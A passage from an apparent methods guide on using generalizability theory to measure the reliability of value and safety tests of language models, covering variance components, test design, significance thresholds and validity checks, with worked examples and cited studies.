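If the models choose between two actions instead of giving ratings, a tester can score the choices 1 and 0 and use the same mean squares. The components then describe differences in probability. For example, a model component of 0.0016 means that the models' rates of choosing security have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. This method works reasonably well when most rates lie between about 20 and 80 per cent. Closer to 0 or 100, effects are less able to add up because a rate cannot go past those limits.

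The alternative is a logistic mixed model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, it includes a normally distributed term for each model, each item and each combination of the two. How much a given effect changes a probability depends on the starting rate. An effect of 0.5 raises a rate of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a rate of 95 per cent only to 97 per cent.

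The noise in a yes-or-no answer is determined by the probability of a yes, so a logistic model has no separate noise component, and the variance shares on the log-odds scale leave noise out. The chapter calls reliability computed from these shares idealized, because it describes a test in which the tester could observe the log-odds directly. To find G for a real test, the tester has to convert the effects back into probabilities and add the noise for the planned number of answers, for example by simulating the test many times.

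### Few models, wide intervals

Calculating the components doesn't require normally distributed data, but the uncertainty of the estimates depends on the number of models. If the models' effects are normal, a variance estimated with five degrees of freedom has a 95 per cent interval from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate. The interval for the expected mean square for models is therefore about 1,620 to 25,000. Subtracting 800 + 360 − 200 = 960 and dividing by 200 gives an interval of about 3 to 120 for the model component, which is estimated at 16.

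G is 1 − 960 ÷ 4,160, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. The interval treats the 960 as exact, which is roughly fair because the 960 comes from many more comparisons than the 4,160 does. With 30 models and the same mean squares, the interval would be 0.64 to 0.87. Adding scenarios or sessions would reduce the error in the models' scores, but six models would still be a small sample of the models that could exist.

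Even with 42 systems, Anand could not estimate the system component precisely, and its interval was wider than the estimate itself. The smallest detectable gap between two systems, which depends only on the error components, was accurate to about 7 per cent. Anand therefore treats the error as the main result and reports G as an interval. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Three versions of one model are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less information about how models differ than three unrelated models would.

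The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. AIMS Foundations' program draws a new sample of models from those tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the components. It does this 2,000 times by default. With six models, only 462 distinct samples are possible, and most contain some model more than once, which makes the models look more alike than they are. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter also describes a Bayesian analysis, which gives a full range of plausible values for each component. With few models, that range depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

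### Why similar models lower G

Reliability depends on the models being compared as well as on the test. In the table, the relative error stays at 4.8 and only the differences between the models change.

| Model component | Standard deviation between models | G |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 points | 0.93 |
| 16 | 4 points | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 points | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 point | 0.17 |

The test's measurement error for each model is the same in all four rows. When the models are more alike, that error is larger relative to the differences between them, so it changes their order more often.

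The choice of models can therefore raise or lower G by itself. Without model A, which scored 67, the other five scores have a variance of 11.3. If the error variance is still 4.8, real differences account for 6.5 and G falls from 0.77 to 0.58. Adding a seventh model with a score of 20 would raise G to 0.98. In both cases the gap between B and C is still 2 points, with a standard error of √(2 × 4.8) = 3.1 points. A tester could get a high G by including one very old or deliberately contrarian model, but this wouldn't help anyone choose between the others.

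In Anand's data, differences between systems made up 16.6 and 19.2 per cent of the variance on the two sets of questions that separated the systems best. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share was between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent on three of the four sets. A value test that separates models of different generations may likewise be unable to rank the newest ones. A low G can mean that the models are similar or that the test is poor, and the error variance helps to distinguish the two. A low G with a standard error of 2 points suggests similar models, while a low G with a standard error of 10 points suggests a poor test.

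### A real study with five models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026) reports a G study of well-known models. The study measures safety behaviour, not values, and a model's score is the share of its answers that count as safe. The four benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model work in steps with simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, divided the question into parts and combined the answers.

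Gringras treated both benchmarks and scaffolds as random because he wanted to know whether models would keep their ranks with other benchmarks and scaffolds. From the safe rates of five models in all 16 benchmark-scaffold combinations, he estimated a G of 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The model variance component was about 0.00069, so the models' general safe rates had a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8 per cent of the "total random variance", so a model's rank depended heavily on the benchmark.

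The interval is so wide because there were only five models. Gringras resampled them 10,000 times, but five models can form only 126 different samples. The normal-theory method used above gives almost the same interval, from 0 to 0.91. The full study analysed 60,112 answers, but these can't make up for the small number of models.

The estimate also moved considerably with decisions about the data.

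| Analysis | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, four benchmarks | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before excluding faulty records | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Six models, one benchmark missing for one of them, by REML | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

Most of the faulty records arose because a service answered 2,000 sycophancy questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Removing those records left Gemini 3 Pro without any sycophancy results, so Gringras excluded the model from the main G study and included it only in the REML analysis. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall safe rate in direct use, 89.6 per cent, but this simple average leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark on which the other models did worst.

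The G study's 58.8 per cent is a share of the variance in averages over hundreds of questions, and the averaging had already removed most of the noise. In a separate analysis of single answers, the same interaction accounts for only 1.9 per cent of the variance, while 77.6 per cent is residual. Differences between the benchmarks themselves are much larger than the interaction, so the G study's total apparently excludes them. An interaction that accounts for little of the single-answer variance can still involve large effects. The model-by-scaffold interaction accounts for 0.5 per cent, yet on sycophancy the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

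Gringras concludes that a single overall safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model, and recommends reporting each model's result on each benchmark. The interval supports this caution, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show an overall score is unreliable, because a G of 0.88 also fits the data. The result also can't be applied to a test that weighs security against freedom. The four benchmarks measure different properties, so a model can reasonably do well on one and badly on another, whereas the scenarios in a value test are supposed to measure the same preference.

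## Choosing a test design and judging a difference between models

The variance components from one study can predict the error of a test with other numbers of scenarios and sessions. Generalizability theory calls this a decision study, or D study. In the example with six models and ratings from 0 to 100, the relative error of a model's score is

relative error = 120 ÷ scenarios + 4 ÷ sessions + 200 ÷ (scenarios × sessions)

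The model-by-scenario variance component is 120, the model-by-session component is 4 and the residual is 200. The component for real differences between models is 16, so G is 16 ÷ (16 + relative error).

### Dividing up 200 answers

Suppose the tester can afford 200 answers per model.

| Scenarios × sessions | Relative error | G |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 0.6 + 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.6 | 0.74 |
| 100 × 2 | 1.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 4.2 | 0.79 |
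| 40 × 5 | 3.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 | 0.77 |
| 20 × 10 | 6.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 7.4 | 0.68 |

The residual adds 1.0 in every row because the number of answers is always 200. With 200 scenarios in one session, most of the error comes from the session, while with 20 scenarios in ten sessions, most comes from the choice of scenarios. The error is smallest when the two interactions contribute equally. This happens when the ratio of scenarios to sessions equals the ratio of the interactions' variance components, here 120 to 4, or 30 to 1. For 200 answers, that means about 77 scenarios and 2.6 sessions. A test with 67 scenarios and three sessions has an error of 4.1, only slightly lower than with 100 scenarios and two sessions.

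Repeating the same prompts is a worse use of the money. Suppose the residual consists of 150 for noise and 50 for the three-way interaction, as in the earlier split. If the tester asks 40 scenarios five times each in a single session, the relative error is

120 ÷ 40 + 4 ÷ 1 + 50 ÷ 40 + 150 ÷ 200 = 9.0

and G is 0.64, lower than in any row of the table. Unlimited repeats would remove only the last term. The error would then be 8.25 and G would be 0.66, which is the most this design can reach.

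Real tests show the same waste. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0 and collected more than 6,300 answers per model. The repeats nearly always agreed, so the median model's answers carried only as much information as 227 independent ones. On MMLU, Messing compared designs that used the same number of calls, and asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design chosen by a D study. On a safety benchmark where most of the variance came from the choice of judge, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

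A test with fewer answers can be more reliable than one with more, if the answers are spread over the right facet. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) analyzes a Californian science test in which pupils carried out practical tasks. G was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters, which give 15 marks per pupil, but 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater, which give only 10. Adding tasks helped more than adding raters because the raters nearly always agreed, while the ranking of the pupils changed a great deal from task to task.

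### How far to trust the plan

A D study is only as reliable as its estimates of the variance components. The model-by-session estimate of 4 came from five sessions and has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 14, and which design looks best depends on the value used within that range.

| Scenarios × sessions | Relative error if the component is 0.3 | Relative error if it is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.9 | 15.6 |
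| 100 × 2 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| 40 × 5 | 4.1 | 6.8 |

The 100 × 2 design is best under the central estimate, but 40 × 5 is safer because its error stays moderate in both cases. The 40 × 5 design also needs fewer new scenarios, though the tester has to wait for more sessions.

Sometimes the data can't show how many runs a test needs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, estimated how many times an auditor should repeat a query. One run gave a G of 0.84 for telling apart different combinations of model and question, but five runs gave a G of only 0.27 for telling apart five wordings of one question put to Google's Gemini. The study estimated that comparing the wordings would require 56 runs, with a lower bound of 19 and no finite upper bound. In 35 per cent of the resampled datasets, the wordings showed no variance beyond noise, so no number of runs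 could have ranked them reliably.

Gringras met a similar limit in his G study of safety behaviour. In his D study, he predicted that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks instead of four of each would raise G from 0.251 to 0.51. But the G study included only five of his six models, and the starting value was so uncertain that the prediction is little more than a guess.

Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors likely to matter, followed by a D study and then the main test. The R package aiEvalR, described in *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, has a function that projects G and Φ for any planned design, but its examples treat the task as the thing measured and the model as a source of error. A tester who wants to compare models has to swap those roles, or the results will show how reliably the test ranks scenarios rather than models.

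### The standard error of a difference

G describes a whole group of models, while most readers want to know about two of them. The variance of the gap between two scores is twice the relative error:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × relative error)

To pass a 95 per cent test, the gap must be more than 1.96 times this standard error.

| Scenarios × sessions | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to pass | True gap that passes 80% of the time |
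|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| 100 × 2 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 40 × 5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 20 × 10 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 40 × 1 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 13.7 |

In the original 40 × 5 study, model A scored 67, B scored 63 and D scored 58. The 9-point gap between A and D passes, but the 4-point gap between A and B doesn't. That isn't evidence that A and B are equal, because the 95 per cent interval for their difference runs from −2 to +10 points, so A could be well ahead. With 40 scenarios in one session, even the gap between A and D would fail.

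The last column matters when planning a test. If the true gap between two models is exactly 6.1 points, the observed gap will fall below 6.1 about half the time because of error. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Didenko and colleagues estimate that a test needs about 1,000 items to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, over four times as many as theirs has.

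Brennan notes that an investigator may prefer to choose a design by its standard error and accept a low coefficient. If the real scores of ten models all lie within 3 points of one another, no practical test will rank them reliably, but a test with a small standard error can still show that the differences are too small to matter.

Anand used the same formula to check published claims. He recovered 17 reported improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and the benchmark's full 80 questions, a difference must be at least 0.54 points to pass, and all 17 improvements were smaller. The improvements could still be real, because this threshold counts disagreement between judges as error, and Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge. That makes it too strict for a paper that claims an improvement only as scored by one named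 judge.

### Why both models need the same scenarios

If each model gets its own 40 scenarios and its own five sessions, scenario and session effects no longer cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Each score then has the absolute error of 7.5 instead of 4.8, and the gap needed to pass rises from 6.1 to 1.96 × √15 = 7.6 points. The tester would need a larger test to bring it back to 6.1.

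With shared scenarios, the tester can also calculate the standard error directly for the two models being compared. They subtract B's average rating from A's in each scenario, then divide the standard deviation of the 40 gaps by √40. This is useful because the component of 120 is an average over all six models, and two versions of one model may react to scenarios more similarly than two unrelated models do.

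But this paired calculation leaves out variation between sessions. If B's answers happen to lean towards freedom in the session tested, all 40 gaps shift together and their spread doesn't change. With one session, the paired method gives a typical standard error of √(2 × (3 + 5)) = 4.0 points, so the tester would accept any gap above 7.8 points as real, when the threshold should be 9.6.

The same applies to wording. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared 15 small open models on multiple-choice tests, using 16 prompt configurations (four wordings of the instructions, each with four orders of the options). They ran each configuration once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. They also split each model's configurations in half and compared the model with itself, so any winner was false. Comparing overall averages produced a winner in 18.7 per cent of the splits.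 Requiring a clear lead in the same direction both with and without worked examples reduced this to 3.6 per cent. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, because the two halves used different prompts.

### Comparing many models or many values

With a 95 per cent test, two identical models will appear to differ one time in 20. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were identical, the chance of at least one false difference would be more than one in three. The risk is the same for a tester who reports only the largest gap, because finding it means comparing all 15 pairs.

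Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Holm's orders the gaps from the clearest to the least clear and relaxes the threshold after each gap that passes, so it detects at least as many differences with the same protection against making any false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. The table applies these corrections to the six scores (67, 63, 61, 58, 56 and 55), treating the standard error of 3.1 as exact.

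| Correction | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | A–D, A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | A–D, A–E, A–F, B–F |
| Holm | A–D, A–E, A–F |
| Bonferroni | A–E, A–F |

With a Bonferroni correction, a gap must exceed 9.1 points instead of 6.1 to count as significant. The 9-point gap between A and D falls just short. It narrowly passes Holm's method, but would fail if the tester allowed for the uncertainty in the standard error, so it is sensible to test those two models again with new scenarios. If the study measures ten values with similar error, there are 150 comparisons and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 11.1 points.

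The Bonferroni correction is somewhat too strict when comparisons overlap. They overlap here because an unlucky set of scenarios for A affects all five of A's gaps. Li and Ni used the max-t method, which estimates the correlations between the gaps and uses them to calculate how large the biggest gap would be by chance. With 210 gaps on one benchmark, a gap had to reach 3.51 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 3.68 under Bonferroni.

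The tester also has to decide which comparisons to include in the correction for multiple testing. Didenko and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to 22 tests, one for each of eleven models on each of two value scales. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct a named group of main tests and labelled the others exploratory. For a value test, it is best to list the comparisons before seeing any scores. A tester who planned only to compare A with D needs no correction, and the 9-point gap between those two models comfortably passes the significance threshold.

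### Fixed or random

All these thresholds treat the 40 scenarios as random, meaning they represent a larger pool. If the claim covers only these 40, the scenarios are fixed, and the model-by-scenario variance counts as real differences instead of error, as Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (2025).

| | Scenarios random | Scenarios fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 16 | 16 + 120 ÷ 40 = 19 |
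| Relative error | 3.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| G | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Gap needed to pass | 6.1 | 3.7 |

The 4-point gap between A and B now passes. The tester can conclude that A supports these 40 restrictions more than B does, including on days that weren't tested, but not that A favours security more than B does in general. Fixing a facet makes every result look better, so it is tempting to fix one in the analysis and then forget that limit when writing the conclusion.

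To decide whether to treat a set of conditions as fixed or random, the tester can ask whether a repeat of the study would use the same set. A hospital that will use a model for 40 listed decisions can treat those decisions as fixed. A test with two options can use both orders, so treating order as fixed loses nothing. Wordings are almost always random, because nobody cares about one particular phrasing. In other cases, the choice depends on the claim. Huebner and colleagues studied school essays marked on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. The scales could be fixed for a claim about writing as one school subject defines it, but for a claim about writing in general they would be a sample of many possible scales.

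Treating wording as random can add a lot of error. Suppose all 40 scenarios use the same instructions, and differences in how models react to instructions have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 points). For a claim meant to hold under any reasonable instructions, the error variance is 4.8 + 9 = 13.8, and a gap between two models must exceed 10.3 points. If the tester instead spreads three sets of instructions evenly over the scenarios, the added variance falls to 3 and the threshold to 7.7 points, with the same number of answers.

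Li and Ni analyse conditions separately if results are usually reported for a specific condition, and average over them otherwise. A paper may report "two-shot accuracy", meaning accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt, so they analyse each number of examples separately. No paper reports accuracy under a particular order of options, so they average over the orders. They recommend making this choice before the analysis and keeping conditions separate when in doubt, because averaging hid cases where the better model changed with the condition. On a science test, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed by 16.6 with two. The average put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

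Fifteen of these 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are less general than they first appear. On the science test, that model's accuracy with two examples rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when the researchers presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat. Analysing the settings separately also has a drawback. In simulations where the ranking was the same in both settings, separate analysis gave the correct verdict for 89.5 per cent of pairs, while averaging showed a difference in nearly all of them.

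System prompts pose a similar problem for value tests. If some customers instruct a model to put safety first and others don't, an average over the two setups doesn't describe the model as either group uses it.

### One configuration against 32

Li and Ni also estimated how reliably a model's results rank individual questions by their difficulty for that model. They recorded whether each model answered 2,365 science questions correctly under all 32 prompt configurations, 16 with no worked examples and 16 with two. With one configuration, the reliability was at most 0.65 for any model. With the average of all 32, it was at least 0.85 for the 13 models that did better than guessing.

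The study measured accuracy and ranked questions, so it doesn't show that one configuration ranks models, or measures values, with a reliability of 0.65. A model's overall score can be steady even when its results on single questions aren't. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B varied by only 1.1 points across the 32 configurations, although its reliability for single questions was 0.65. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B varied by 52 points, mostly because of the worked examples.

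The finding applies most directly to claims about single scenarios, such as that model A opposes a particular quarantine order. An answer under one wording is weak evidence for such a claim. Scenarios without a right answer could be more or less sensitive to the prompt than science questions, and only a crossed test of values can determine which.

Differences between models were more stable. Li and Ni repeatedly used half the wordings to determine which of two models was ahead, then checked the result on the other half. The order reversed in 34 of 1,324 checks. When they wrote four new wordings for the science test, 1 of 93 established leads reversed. Their formal guarantee covers only the original configurations, so the evidence that the results extend further comes from these checks. All the wordings used the same multiple-choice format.

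### What a report must state

Papers that compare systems with a model as judge usually omit details that readers need to interpret the results. In Anand's audit of 227 such papers, about 91 per cent named the judge and 70 per cent gave the number of items, but only 46 per cent reported any uncertainty, 39 per cent gave the judge's exact version, and 16 per cent controlled the order in which the judge saw the answers.

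For the six-model example, the essential information fits in a short table.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Range claimed | Public measures that protect people by restricting a freedom, on any day, for these model versions and this prompt format |
| Counts per facet | 6 models, 40 scenarios, 5 sessions, 1 wording of each scenario, 1 answer per cell |
| Dates and versions | Exact version, host and settings of each model, with the date and time of every session |
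| Components with 95% intervals | Model 16 (3 to 120), model-by-scenario 120 (92 to 157), model-by-session 4 (0.3 to 14), residual 200 (182 to 221) |
| Smallest difference that passes | 6.1 points for one planned comparison, 9.1 for all 15 pairs with Bonferroni |

A total number of answers can't replace separate counts of models, languages, repeats and items. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) planned 14,130 questions for each prompt condition, putting 157 items to nine models in two languages, with five repeats. A conclusion about differences between models in general therefore rests on nine models. The study also discloses that it ran its two prompt conditions in separate periods, so readers can see that a difference between the conditions might come from the wording or from changes to the models in the meantime.

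Readers can use the variance components to answer questions that the tester didn't ask. For example, someone who plans to run 100 scenarios in four sessions can put those numbers into the formula and find that a gap of 4.6 points between models would be large enough to count as a real difference. They could not work this out from a G of 0.77 alone.

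## Checking that the stable part is a value

A high G means that the differences between models would reappear in a new test of the same kind, but it doesn't show what causes them. In the six-model example, model A's average support for restrictions was 67 out of 100. A may favour security, or it may simply tend to give high numbers. The analysis would count that tendency, like any constant form effect, in the model component, and G would rise.

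The tester can check whether A's apparent lean towards security is a value by turning the ratings into a flip pair, which means also asking A how far it supports lifting each restriction. Consistent answers would average 33. If A averages 67 again, the apparent lean was only a habit of giving high ratings, like the pull towards the affirmative verdict that Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna.

### Reliable answers to meaningless questions

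A questionnaire given to people can look reliable even when it measures nothing. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, re-examined three studies by Maul. In one, Maul replaced "intelligence" in a questionnaire with the invented word "gavagai", so people rated statements about whether they could change how gavagai they were. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.91. In the other two, people rated dummy Latin text or item numbers with no statements, and alpha was 0.96 both times.

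When Arias and colleagues repeated the gavagai study with 610 people, 81 per cent had given the word a meaning of their own, which explains their consistent answers. With wholly invented adjectives, the answers of 548 people fitted three habits: choosing the midpoint, disagreeing, and answering more or less at random. Someone who disagrees with everything scores lower on every item than someone who always picks the midpoint, so the items correlate even though they have no content. A simulation of 200 respondents with four such habits gave an alpha of 0.87. Language models with different answering habits could give a value test high reliability in the same way.

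### How reliability limits agreement

To learn what a score means, the tester has to compare it with another measure, and noise limits how closely the two can agree. Suppose real differences between models have a variance of 4 and error adds 6, for a reliability of 0.40. The error is unrelated to the other measure, so it doesn't make the two vary together any more than before. But it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 2 to √10 = 3.16. A correlation is the covariance (how much two measures vary together) divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks by a factor of 2 ÷ 3.16 = 0.63, which is √0.40. Even with a perfect criterion, an error-free measure of the same value, these scores would correlate at no more than 0.63. In general,

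observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the other measure has a reliability of 0.70, the limit falls to √(0.40 × 0.70) = 0.53.

The formula also works in reverse to correct an observed correlation for noise, so 0.35 becomes 0.35 ÷ 0.53 = 0.66. This correction is appropriate for judging whether two tests measure the same preference, but not for estimating how well a model's actual rating predicts its free text, because the actual rating still contains the noise.

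The errors in the two measures must also be independent. If both tests ran in the same session or used the same scorer, they may share errors that raise the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.53 would inflate it further. The reliability used in the correction must also count the right sources of variance as error. In the earlier example, the reliability for 40 scenarios in one session was 0.71 for consistency between scenarios in that session and 0.57 for new scenarios on a new day. If the second measure uses other scenarios on another day, the correction should use 0.57.

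With few models, the correction is too uncertain to be very useful. The G of 0.77 from six models had an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so even with a perfectly reliable criterion, the tester might have to divide the observed correlation by anything from 0.64 to 0.98. Corrected correlations can even exceed 1. The tester should also report the uncorrected correlation.

### Two values, two methods

A habit that affects both measures will make them agree, whatever the models value. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a procedure that guards against this. It has three steps when applied to language models.

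1. Choose two values that a model could hold independently, such as security and achievement.
2. Measure both values by two methods that have as little as possible in common, such as ratings on a scale and free text read by an outside scorer.
3. Correlate the scores across models, for the same value measured by different methods and for different values measured by the same method.

Here are invented results from two tests in which every score has a reliability of 0.90.

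| Correlation across models | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security by ratings, security by free text | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Achievement by ratings, achievement by free text | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Security and achievement, both by ratings | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Security and achievement, both by free text | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In test 1, a model that rates security highly also tends to express it in free text, and its security score barely predicts its achievement score. Psychologists call agreement between methods convergent validity, and the separation of different values discriminant validity. In test 2, a model's ratings for security mostly predict its other ratings, probably because some models rate everything highly. Both tests have the same reliabilities, so checking reliability wouldn't detect this problem.

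The check needs many models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.31 to 0.79, but with six the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.95.

Relative scores such as win rates complicate the comparison between values, because one value can rise only if others fall. With ten unrelated values that vary equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.11 between them. With only two values, such as security and freedom, the correlation is exactly −1. A tester who offers only those two options can't show that the test distinguishes one value from the other, so they have to add a third.

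### From ratings to choices to free text

Besides ranking values by each method, Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether the ratings given by their 35 configurations predict their choices. They used situations from four collections covering everyday problems, moral choices and AI policy. The models rated each ready-made response on its own, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They also chose between the same responses in pairs, in both orders. The researchers scored a choice 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the one it had rated lower, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied, so choosing at random would average 0.5.

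Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough readable answers to calculate this score. Fourteen of the other 18 were base models, which have no training in following instructions. Ten of the 17 met every condition the researchers had set for concluding that the relation holds across the collections, and their median score was 0.73.

The other seven configurations fell short because they had too few readable answers in at least one collection. All 17 scored above chance in every collection, and all 17 overall results were statistically significant after a Holm correction. So ratings do predict choices, at least in these open models, though far from perfectly.

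The evidence for free text is weaker. As reported earlier, agreement dropped from .73 between ratings and choices to .43 between ratings and free text. Part of that drop may come from the materials, because ratings and choices used the same ready-made responses with the same value labels, while free text introduced new wording and a scorer. Noise may also contribute. The researchers collected one answer per prompt at temperature 0, so they have no reliability estimate for correcting the .43.

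Chetvergov and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings and free text resembled each other more when they came from the same situation than from two different ones. Same-situation pairs were more alike in all 18 configurations with usable data, by a median of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the main scorer found no values in almost half of the free-text answers. No configuration reached the required 80 per cent coverage in all four collections, so they treat the question as open. Their result can easily be misread as a finding of no connection.

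In a final comparison, each model chose between its own earlier free-text answer and the ready-made responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answer, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. This could reflect stable values, but a preference for the model's own style or for fuller answers would produce the same result.

### Questionnaires and likely replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used a method that is closer to everyday use and needs no scorer. The researchers took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in a values questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing security, for example, if people who valued security tended to identify with it. For eight open models, the researchers calculated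 the probability that the model would write each reply, then averaged the log probabilities for each value.

The 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but they use the same method. The average correlation between the 40-item version and the reply probabilities was 0.31, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.72 across the models.

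One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. When the researchers asked models whether a text measured a particular value or personality trait, the models did well on questionnaire items but were close to chance on the replies. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious, answers to items on the same personality trait became less consistent in all eight models. Answers to items on the same value became less consistent in only five of the eight, which is weak evidence.

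Role instructions also affected the two methods differently. When a system prompt told models to answer as, for example, someone over 80 or someone on the political left, their questionnaire answers mostly shifted toward those groups' answers in real surveys. The reply probabilities also shifted, but on average these shifts did not resemble the differences among people.

Reply probabilities may not measure a model's values any better than questionnaires do, so a mismatch between the two doesn't establish that questionnaires misrepresent those values. In the questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained 53 per cent of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent for randomly assigned labels. For the reply probabilities, the value label explained about 4 per cent, no more than random labels would. The average of the replies labelled "security" may therefore be mostly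 noise. If the questionnaire profile had a reliability of 0.74 and the reply profile only 0.20, then even with identical underlying priorities the two profiles would correlate at √(0.74 × 0.20) = 0.38, not far above the observed 0.31.

The replies do carry some information about values. When the researchers used people's ratings of the replies instead of the models' probabilities, the value labels explained 8 per cent of the variance, against about 2 per cent by chance. But the probability of an exact reply also depends on its length and style, though the gap between the methods remained when the researchers adjusted for length. The study is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire doesn't predict which of these replies a model is likely to write, but much weaker evidence that the models have a different, stable set of values when they write.

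### One tendency behind 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* bears on the other half of the check, whether one method can tell different traits apart. Fifty models, including GPT-5.4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 45 questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, political attitudes and Schwartz's values. The researchers gave each model one score per questionnaire and looked for principal components, the weighted sums of these scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

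A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 models, the largest component would account for about 8 per cent by chance. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with it stronger than 0.5, either positive or negative. A test of emotional control and a test of empathy largely measured the same difference between models.

The researchers think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experience. Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged 289 items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with items that would make a person look good. The variance between models fell by about 61 per cent when the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human. This fits the researchers' interpretation, but asking for typical answers could make models more alike on any subject.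 All the rated properties together explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component.

Broad tendencies like this can be very repeatable, so a tester who looked only at repeatability would be reassured. The models' averages over the 35 repeated items mentioned earlier correlated at .915 between the two administrations.

The researchers chose weights that brought out a main dimension of difference within each questionnaire, instead of using the standard scoring, and used a single score for all ten of Schwartz's values. Their result therefore doesn't show that 47 per cent of a security score is an answering habit. The usual value score subtracts a model's mean rating, which removes a general habit of agreeing but probably not a preference for admirable statements, since benevolence sounds more admirable than power.

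### Is inconsistency always noise?

A model may also seem to have no stable values because its choices contradict one another. Elo ratings and similar methods treat these contradictions as noise. They assume that each option has a fixed score, and that a chooser adds a random amount to each score and picks the option with the higher total. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) calls this a random utility model if the random amounts are independent and come from the same distribution, though economists often use the term more broadly. Under these assumptions, a language model has one ranking of the options and sometimes departs from it by chance.

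The assumption implies strong stochastic transitivity, which a tester can check. Suppose a language model chooses option A over B in 70 per cent of its answers, and B over C in 60 per cent. A then scores higher than B, and B higher than C, so the distance from A to C is greater than the distance from A to B or from B to C. The model must therefore choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common version that adds the distances as log-odds, the figure is 78 per cent. A rate of 65 per cent would break the rule even though the language model would still choose A more often than C. At 40 per cent, it would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

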